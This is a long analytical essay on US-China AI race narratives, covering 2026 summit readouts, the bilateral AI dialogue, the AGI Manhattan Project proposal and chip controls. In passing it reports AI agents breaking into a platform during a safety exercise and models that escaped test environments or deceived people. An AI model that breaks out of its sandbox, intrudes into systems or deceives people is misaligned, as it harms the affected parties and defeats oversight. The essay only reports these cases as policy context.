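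A Chinese agreement to use the term "superintelligence" would have meant less than it seems. Trump uses the word as a new name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial intelligence" is inaccurate. American forecasters use it for a future technology, so a reader who knew the forecasts but not Trump's usage could conclude from the fact sheet that the two presidents expected that technology soon and had arranged talks about it.

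Chinese editors again used different terms in Xi's and Trump's remarks after the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to guard against the risks of *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence", and keep it under human control. A paragraph later, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence". Readers unaware of the September dispute might think the terms refer to two different technologies.

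According to the readout, Trump proposed cooperation on AI, while Xi spoke of narrower "communication and coordination" against risks. The two sides jointly committed only to writing an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* nevertheless cites the readout as evidence that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI.

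### Whether the November exchange took place

Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first session of the dialogue during the September trade talks, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, a commerce ministry spokesman said in a CCTV report carried by Wallstreetcn. He called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Diplomats from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the officials who negotiate tariffs were now handling the subject.

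The ministry later said the next session would take place by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On November 10 Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

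Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both thought at least some minimal limits would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The Chinese readout does not mention a session of the dialogue, and on November 21, nine days before the deadline, it was still unclear whether officials had held one separately.

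After the trip, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout contains only the general statement about human control and does not mention the military. The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent is the only source for the more specific promise.

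The incident channel also lacked details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

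### How state media answered American race talk

Commentators in state media responded to the summit by accepting competition but rejecting the idea that one country must lose. People's Daily's *中美八点成果共识，这一点为何居首？* (2026), a signed commentary on the newspaper's app, says that "fairness" between the two countries rules out zero-sum games and pursuing "one-sided absolute advantage". That passage is about the whole relationship, including trade, so it may not be a reply to the "decisive advantage" in American essays, although it sounds like one. When the commentary turns to AI, it quotes Xi's line about playing to one's strengths.

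China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) argued that healthy competition stimulates innovation, while closed doors and trade barriers raise its cost. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, wrote that China and the United States had to "fight side by side" against the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao summarised that post in *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026) and also reported that Trump did not want to "integrate" the two countries' AI programmes and intended to keep America's technological lead.

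The fullest answer to the race narrative is an article by Li Yan on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank in Beijing. Li describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone speeds up despite growing calls to slow down, because nobody wants to stop alone. Li warns against an AI version of "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and denies that the winner will take all.

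Li thus agrees with the American forecasters about why nobody slows down, but not about what the winner would get. The article's evidence of danger is recent incidents, such as models that broke out of test environments or deceived people, rather than predictions about 2027.

None of these three articles names an American text about the race, such as the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, the AI Action Plan or Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which came out less than two weeks before the summit. Li's sentence about calls to brake could describe Amodei's essay. Li also wants the two countries to jointly control the "pace" (*jiezou*, 节奏) of development, and Diao Daming of Renmin University uses the same word in a state radio report, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026). But "pace" is an ordinary word in both languages. Xi had also just called on both countries to develop and manage AI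 well, and Chinese scholars usually build on what Xi has said.

China responded to the American AI Action Plan indirectly, if at all. Three days after the plan's release in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. The contrast with an American plan for dominance suited Beijing, but the conference takes place every July, and Li would probably have made the proposal anyway.

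The foreign ministry also avoided the subject of a race when a journalist's question gave it a chance to discuss one. On September 28 a foreign reporter suggested that the new dialogue reflected American thinking more than Chinese, because it focused on safety and warnings instead of the wider ethical rules that Beijing had favoured. The spokesman Guo Jiakun did not dispute this description. He replied that China still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is also willing to talk to Washington (etnet, *《中美關係》中國外交部*, 2026).

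Less official commentators were more suspicious. One, named Chen, told Asia Times that Washington was using AI talks to push through global rules that would leave other countries permanently behind. This view also treats AI as a race, in which the United States is trying to decide the outcome through regulation. Officials had little reason to make this accusation in public while they were trying to stabilise relations with Trump.

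### The awakening predicted for mid-2026

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 China's leader would commit the country to the race by nationalising AI research and concentrating chips at one site. Xi made a major public intervention on AI in July 2026, very close to the predicted time, but he used it to promote open models, safety and an international organisation. The Chinese state's actions on computing power, companies and models are a better test, and Kyle Chan had found no sign of a race in any of the three in February 2026.

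**Computing power.** The Five-Year Plan gives Beijing more say over where local governments build data centres, and continues work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused centres. Schaefer sees this as an attempt to waste fewer chips. The planners also want organisations to rent computing from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, because only about 28 percent of Chinese organisations use cloud services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

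Alvin Graylin learned in Shanghai that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they reach through partners abroad. The state therefore cannot easily gather those chips at one power station in China. This may change, since the United States issued rules on November 16 to restrict remote access to some advanced chips (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Companies that lose this access will depend more on what Beijing can allocate.

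Graylin writes that DeepSeek "is now partially state-owned", which would make it the closest match to the scenario's state-backed champion. He does not identify the shareholder, the size of the stake or his source, so the claim needs confirmation from a company filing or an investor. Even if he is right, a partial stake is much less than nationalisation. He also expects DeepSeek to keep its models open, which by Chan's test is evidence against a race.

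Graylin adds that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could hurt them there. Officials would not need to negotiate if they had already taken over the industry. According to Ben Murphy of CSET, the Five-Year Plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that alarmed American policymakers in July 2026, came from Moonshot AI, not DeepSeek.

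The evidence on open models is less clear. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. Heads of Chinese AI labs told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that the labs may not have been informed, officials may disagree, or the planned restriction may be narrower than a general ban on open models.

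Xi's support for open source in the same month suggests that he had not decided on a general ban. Restrictions would not necessarily indicate a race. Arcesati thinks Beijing may want to stop know-how from leaking abroad or may be worried about dangerous models, and Schaefer points out that companies have their own commercial reasons to close expensive models. If Beijing adopts controls, their scope will help show which explanation is right. A rule against releasing models that could help with cyberattacks would fit a concern about safety, while a ban on sharing any leading model with foreigners would look much more like the awakening in *AI 2027*.

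## The American side: the AGI Manhattan Project proposal, chip controls and the self-fulfilling argument

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. This is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

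Claims like Helberg's would become true if they frightened China into racing. The commission's proposal has had no visible effect of this kind. American chip export controls, which Washington greatly expanded in October 2022, have changed Chinese policy far more, but in that case Beijing was reacting to an American action rather than a forecast.

### What the commissioners proposed

Under the commission's plan, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items the project needs a "DX rating", which puts orders for them ahead of other customers' orders. The project would mostly pay private companies, whereas the original Manhattan Project had its own laboratories and factories.

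The commissioners use a general form of the race narrative. They argue that whichever country gets ahead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where there is a first-mover advantage. They apply this to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. They offer no timeline forecast for AGI, and they never mention AGI in the 27 pages on AI that follow the recommendations.

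Leopold Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners, since he had called for a new Manhattan Project in *Situational Awareness* five months earlier. The shared phrase is weak evidence of this, because Americans often use it for a large government research effort. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman used it in 2017, when he claimed to American intelligence officials that China already had a Manhattan Project for AGI and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

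### The Chinese sources in the chapter

The commissioners cite many Chinese sources on AI, including these:

| Subject | Chinese sources | What the commissioners use them for |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | The State Council's 2017 AI plan; a 2019 text by the investor Kai-Fu Lee | China's goal of leading in AI by 2030; AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment" |
| Foreign technology | A speech by Xi Jinping in the party journal Qiushi | The need to end dependence on "chokepoint" technologies |
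| Computing power | Orders from the state planning commission; an article by Liu Liehong; state media | New data centres and a national computing network |
| Data | State Council documents from 2016 and 2020; the National Data Administration | Treating data as an economic resource, like land or labour |
| Military AI | PLA media; technical journals | Drones, reconnaissance and help for commanders |
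| Diplomacy | A 2021 foreign ministry position paper | China's reluctance to limit military AI |
| Robots | A blog post by a former PLA officer, Fu Qianshao | Humanoid robots as substitutes for soldiers in an invasion of Taiwan |

The commissioners do not use any of these sources to show that China is racing to AGI. The sources range in authority from a State Council plan to a retired officer's blog, but even the most authoritative are about other subjects.

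An American forecast could return to Washington as a Chinese threat only if at least one of these Chinese authors had repeated it. The commissioners quote no passage that does so. The 2017 plan sets deadlines for industry and science but none for AGI. Lee borrows a comparison from American history, but he uses it to describe a board game match that had already been played.

The commissioners attribute the "Sputnik moment" to "Chinese commentators", but their only source is Lee's text, which the Asia Society published in English. They also repeat the unlikely story that Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo set off China's AI push.

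The commissioners could have made a better case. In April 2023 the Politburo had called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term that can mean AGI, and Beijing had a state-backed institute with the same term in its name. The commissioners discuss neither in their section on AI. Either would have given Helberg's claim some support, without showing that China expected AGI soon.

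Much of the reported evidence is hard to reconcile with a Chinese Manhattan Project. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that so many models wasted computing power. Regulators expected companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to supply thousands more that the models would refuse to answer. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers. By June 2024 the central government had put about $6.2 billion into its national data-centre project, and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. This is a large industrial programme, but it spreads computing around the country and serves many users.

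### Lovely's criticism and the case for secrecy

The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The report therefore contained no evidence for Helberg's claim, yet Reuters printed the claim unchallenged in a 300-word story that far more people would read.

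Lovely is right about AGI, although he understated the number of endnotes. He gave 344 for the whole report, but this chapter alone has more than 600. The commissioners cited a great deal of evidence about China, but none about AGI, the subject of their first recommendation.

He also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners wrote of "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". They defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI and the second is closer to superintelligence, so it is unclear what would have counted as success for the programme. These errors are good reasons to doubt the commissioners' understanding of AI, but they are not evidence about what Beijing was doing.

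Lovely's evidence about Chinese intentions is weaker than his criticism of the commission. He notes that the 2017 plan's target for the AI industry in 2030 was only somewhat above a current market forecast, and infers that Beijing wanted ordinary industrial growth. But officials set that target five years before ChatGPT, and they could have become much more ambitious by 2024. He also cites Xi's calls for dialogue and the party's July 2024 statement on AI safety, but warns that leaders have reasons to exaggerate their goodwill.

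That warning also supports the opposing view, because a government can conceal a weapons programme, and one that was racing to AGI might talk in public about safety and compare AI's benefits to those of electricity. Lovely accepts that he cannot rule out that China is racing, but he argues that Helberg made a positive claim and so should have produced the evidence. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

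We also can't assume that secret evidence would support the alarm. Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens.

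Helberg also gave Reuters an argument that does not depend on China's plans. He said that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. By this reasoning, the United States should want AGI first even if nobody else is trying to build it. Lovely's criticism does not apply to that argument, but if nobody else is trying, an American programme would start a race rather than respond to one.

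In a reply that Lovely added to his article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after it won. Gwern argued that a visible American AGI would show other governments that the technology was possible and give them a reason to rush, so American success, rather than an American forecast, would finally make Beijing race. The American lead might last a year or two, and Gwern saw no plan for using it short of sabotage or war.

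Gwern relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu reported no Chinese Manhattan Project and a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any breakthrough. He has long expected China to overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions. These are one visitor's impressions from 2024, but two years later speakers at the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing expressed similar confidence in China's ability to copy.

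Foreign readers could easily have overestimated the proposal's official standing. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes an advisory commission's recommendation to Congress. Foreign newspapers similarly treat Global Times editorials as more official than they are. But neither Rong and Hu's essay on AGI and war nor the state-linked articles on the 2026 Washington summit mention the proposal.

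### A race with a different finish line

American officials and companies kept talking about a race in 2025 and 2026, but many of them no longer meant a race to AGI. OpenAI still wrote about the race and AGI together. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, it said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. China's 2017 plan sets 2030 as a deadline for research and industry, but next to a claim that AGI is near, the date looks like a Chinese deadline for AGI.

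This is probably the clearest case of a Chinese text contributing to the American race narrative. The text was authoritative and the date was real, but the date's meaning changed between the Chinese text and the American account of it. OpenAI also stood to benefit from the more alarming reading. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the company's comments, where it used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, wider government use of AI and fewer copyright limits on training data.

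Politicians drew similar conclusions. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in Lawfare, feared that an American pause for safety could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden AI developers with rules. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which means accepting military AI that may not do quite what its users intend.

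None of them depended on a forecast of AGI. Some of Trump's advisers rejected the forecasts. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" that events had "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. That is a competition for customers, and it resembles Beijing's support for open models more than it resembles a Manhattan Project.

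### Why Washington restricted chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Fear of losing a race had been building for some time. The National Security Commission on AI, many of whose members came from the technology industry, had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in its 2021 report.

Transformer also links the chip controls to AGI forecasts, saying the administration acted partly because officials thought that AGI was coming and that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Citing WIRED, it attributes the key work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

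Belief in imminent AGI can explain the 2022 chip controls only in part. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer itself reports that the idea gained ground among senior officials after ChatGPT's release, although a few of the people who designed the controls may have held it earlier. The belief better explains what followed. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China and to keeping it from winning in AI.

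Officials also had military reasons for the chip controls that did not depend on AGI. An army can use advanced chips to process satellite images, guide drones or simulate weapons. The commissioners consider technologies such as chips "force multipliers", which speed up progress in many fields, and cite a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in support. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could support the controls for that reason.

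### Self-reliance before and after October 2022

Chinese leaders responded to American pressure by seeking to make more technology at home. In March 2023, as China reorganised its science ministry, the State Council said that global competition and foreign "containment" required faster progress towards "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". In April 2024 the city of Beijing offered to subsidise companies that bought Chinese-controlled AI chips, aiming for complete self-reliance in the hardware and software of its AI data centres by 2027. A month later the third phase of a national chip fund raised $47.5 billion.

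The city's 2027 AI deadline is for buying Chinese equipment. The city announced it a year before the *AI 2027* scenario appeared, so the shared year is a coincidence, though an American reader could think the scenario inspired the deadline.

The commissioners think that the controls, together with China's desire for better AI, made its chip industry develop faster and led to "significant additional spending and experimentation". Their account of Chinese policy before 2022 suggests that much of this would have happened anyway:

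- In 2006 the government adopted a 15-year programme to raise China's own capacity for innovation.
- From 2014, by one estimate, state-led investment in chips exceeded $150 billion in ten years.
- The 2015 policy "Made in China 2025" included a target of 40 percent for Chinese-made chips in mobile phones on the home market.
- In 2018 a state newspaper published a list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies, including the machines that print circuits on chips.
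- In 2021 Xi told scientists to "resolutely win the battle over key core technologies".

The motives were also older than the controls. The commissioners describe a fear of domination by technologically superior foreigners that goes back to Mao's time, a search for new industries as old ones decline, and preparation for a possible war over Taiwan. The controls strengthened these motives because a foreign supplier had now actually cut China off.

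The United States had already restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, including the licensed version of Google's Android operating system. Huawei developed a substitute, HarmonyOS, which foreign critics dismissed at first and which now runs on more than 900 million devices. The company is trying to develop substitutes in AI too, with its own chips and programming tools, in part because Washington might someday block the American ones. But it had announced its plan for a complete set of AI products in October 2018, before the restrictions, and they made that commercial plan more urgent.

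China imported $42.5 billion of chip-making equipment in 2023, and its purchases reached a new high in the first seven months of 2024, apparently because it was buying what it could before the next restriction. But this spending is also a poor measure of how hard China was pushing in AI, because many of the new factories make older chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines.

The commissioners' chapter also shows how China's reaction to American controls can be used in Washington as evidence of a Chinese challenge. The commissioners say the controls sped up China's chip industry, and they also treat its effort to catch up as part of that challenge. Both may be true, but a member of Congress who read only about the $47.5 billion fund would see an aggressive rival and miss that China was partly responding to American controls.

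There is some evidence for each step of a feedback loop between the two countries, and none of the steps required Chinese officials to read a forecast of AGI. Americans read China's 2017 plan and feared losing their lead. An official US commission recommended tighter controls, which the administration later imposed. Chinese leaders cited containment as a reason for self-reliance, and Americans cited the resulting programmes as a reason for concern.

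### The argument, premise by premise

The self-fulfilling argument is nearly as old as China's 2017 AI plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished the abstract of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, four months after the plan's release. They separated the risks of talking about a race from those of actually having one, and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to present AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

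They thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a few talented researchers and China's announcement of ambitious national goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a stronger position, arguing in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, against the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer quotes him calling it a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer's account is not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of it.

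Jinghan Zeng found that fear became a reason to spend more in both countries. If each side sees the other's spending as a threat, spending can rise even if neither wants dominance.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Influential Americans claim that China is racing to AGI and that the winner will gain a decisive advantage.
2. When they make the claim, it is false or greatly exaggerated.
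3. The United States acts on it.
4. Chinese leaders learn of the claim or of the American actions, and conclude that they must race too.
5. China then does what the Americans said it was already doing.

The first premise is easy to support, since Altman made such a claim in 2017 and Aschenbrenner and Helberg did in 2024. The second, that the claim was false when made, is more likely true than not, because there is little sign that China has centralised its computing or set a date for AGI. But specialists such as Matthew Johnson dispute that premise, and if they are right, the argument fails.

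The third premise is partly true. The race narrative helped to justify the chip controls, and American companies have used it against regulation. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Manhattan Project proposal is a weaker example because it shows only what some Americans wanted. The US government can frighten China's with such a programme only if it starts one or seems about to.

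There is good evidence about the actions in the fourth premise but very little about the claim. The State Council's complaint about containment concerns what Washington did. Paul Triolo thinks Chinese leaders fear an American race to AGI, but he bases this on a readout that does not mention AGI.

One piece of evidence about the effect of American rhetoric comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line, in which the United States declares itself in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This fits the argument's prediction that race talk will do harm by weakening the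 cautious side in the other country. But it is a second-hand remark from one person, and two months later Chinese standards experts published a framework with stronger warnings about losing control of AI.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on whether the race is over chips or AGI. China has put more money and effort into chips since 2022, so the argument has some force there. But China was already trying to make its own chips, so "self-reinforcing" describes that rivalry better than "self-fulfilling". In AGI, China has not visibly done what Helberg said it was doing. It has no known central programme, and it continued to encourage open models.

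Hegseth's statement about imperfect alignment suggests that the race narrative can do damage even if China never joins the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that people would cut corners on safety, and an American official's belief in the race is enough for that to happen.

### Rivalry without a forecast

All of this might have happened even if nobody had published a date for AGI. The United States and China were already rivals over trade, Taiwan and military power. Each had an army that wanted better weapons and companies that wanted subsidies and customers. On this view, people used new words from the forecasts to describe policies they would have wanted anyway.

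The commercial motives are easy to document. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. He was testifying about the misuse of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post declaring that America "Must Win the AI War". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the largest American technology firms as having become "too strategically important" to fail.

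Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. The race narrative does not decide policy by itself, since people who accept it disagree about exports.

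The change of administration in 2025 was an imperfect test of whether talk of an AI race depends on expecting AGI soon. Many of Biden's officials took the prospect of AGI seriously, and several of Trump's did not. The race language survived, which suggests that it does not depend on that expectation. Chip policy did change, since Trump's adviser David Sacks preferred to have Chinese AI running on American hardware. Belief in imminent AGI may therefore influence how Washington competes more than whether it competes. But Trump's advisers also had different ties to the industry, so we cannot attribute the whole change to their views on AGI.

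The commissioners cite an estimate that the Chinese government provided at least $230.9 billion in support for electric vehicles and their batteries between 2009 and 2023, more than the estimate for state-led chip investment between 2014 and early 2024. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but both are very large. Nobody had forecast that batteries would let one country dominate the world, so Beijing evidently spends on this scale for the sake of growth, exports and independence.

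This comparison weakens the claim that American forecasts drove Chinese investment in AI. It does not clear the forecasts entirely. China could have subsidised AI for its usual reasons and still have pushed harder, or listened less to its safety experts, because of American talk about dominance. The two explanations predict different behaviour in several places:

| Where to look | If forecasts of AGI drive China | If ordinary rivalry and business drive it |
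|---|---|---|
| Timing | Policy changes soon after a forecast becomes well known, without a new American measure | Policy changes after sanctions, new products or regular planning dates |
| Spending | Huge computing clusters under central control | Chip factories, cloud services, robots and applications |
| Other technologies | AI receives exceptional treatment | AI receives much the same support as batteries or quantum technology |
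| Internal documents | Officials mention dates for AGI or a decisive advantage | Officials mention growth, security and dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Looser chip controls | China buys every advanced chip it can | China continues to protect its own chipmakers |

Most of the public evidence fits the last column. The State Council spoke of containment, the money went largely to chips and applications, and Beijing limited its purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Chinese suppliers. Chinese officials may have limited those purchases because they had always preferred domestic chips, or because they had learned from the controls that Washington could cut off their supply again. If they learned this from the controls, loosening them would not undo that effect.

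Internal documents would be the best evidence, but they are the hardest to get. A Chinese planning memo that cited *Situational Awareness* as a reason to concentrate computing power would show that an American forecast had influenced a decision. A memo that cited only the October 2022 chip controls would suggest that the controls had influenced it instead. American records could be just as useful, because they might show whether the officials who wrote the controls discussed a date for AGI. If they did, a forecast affected China through Washington, even if nobody in Beijing had read it.
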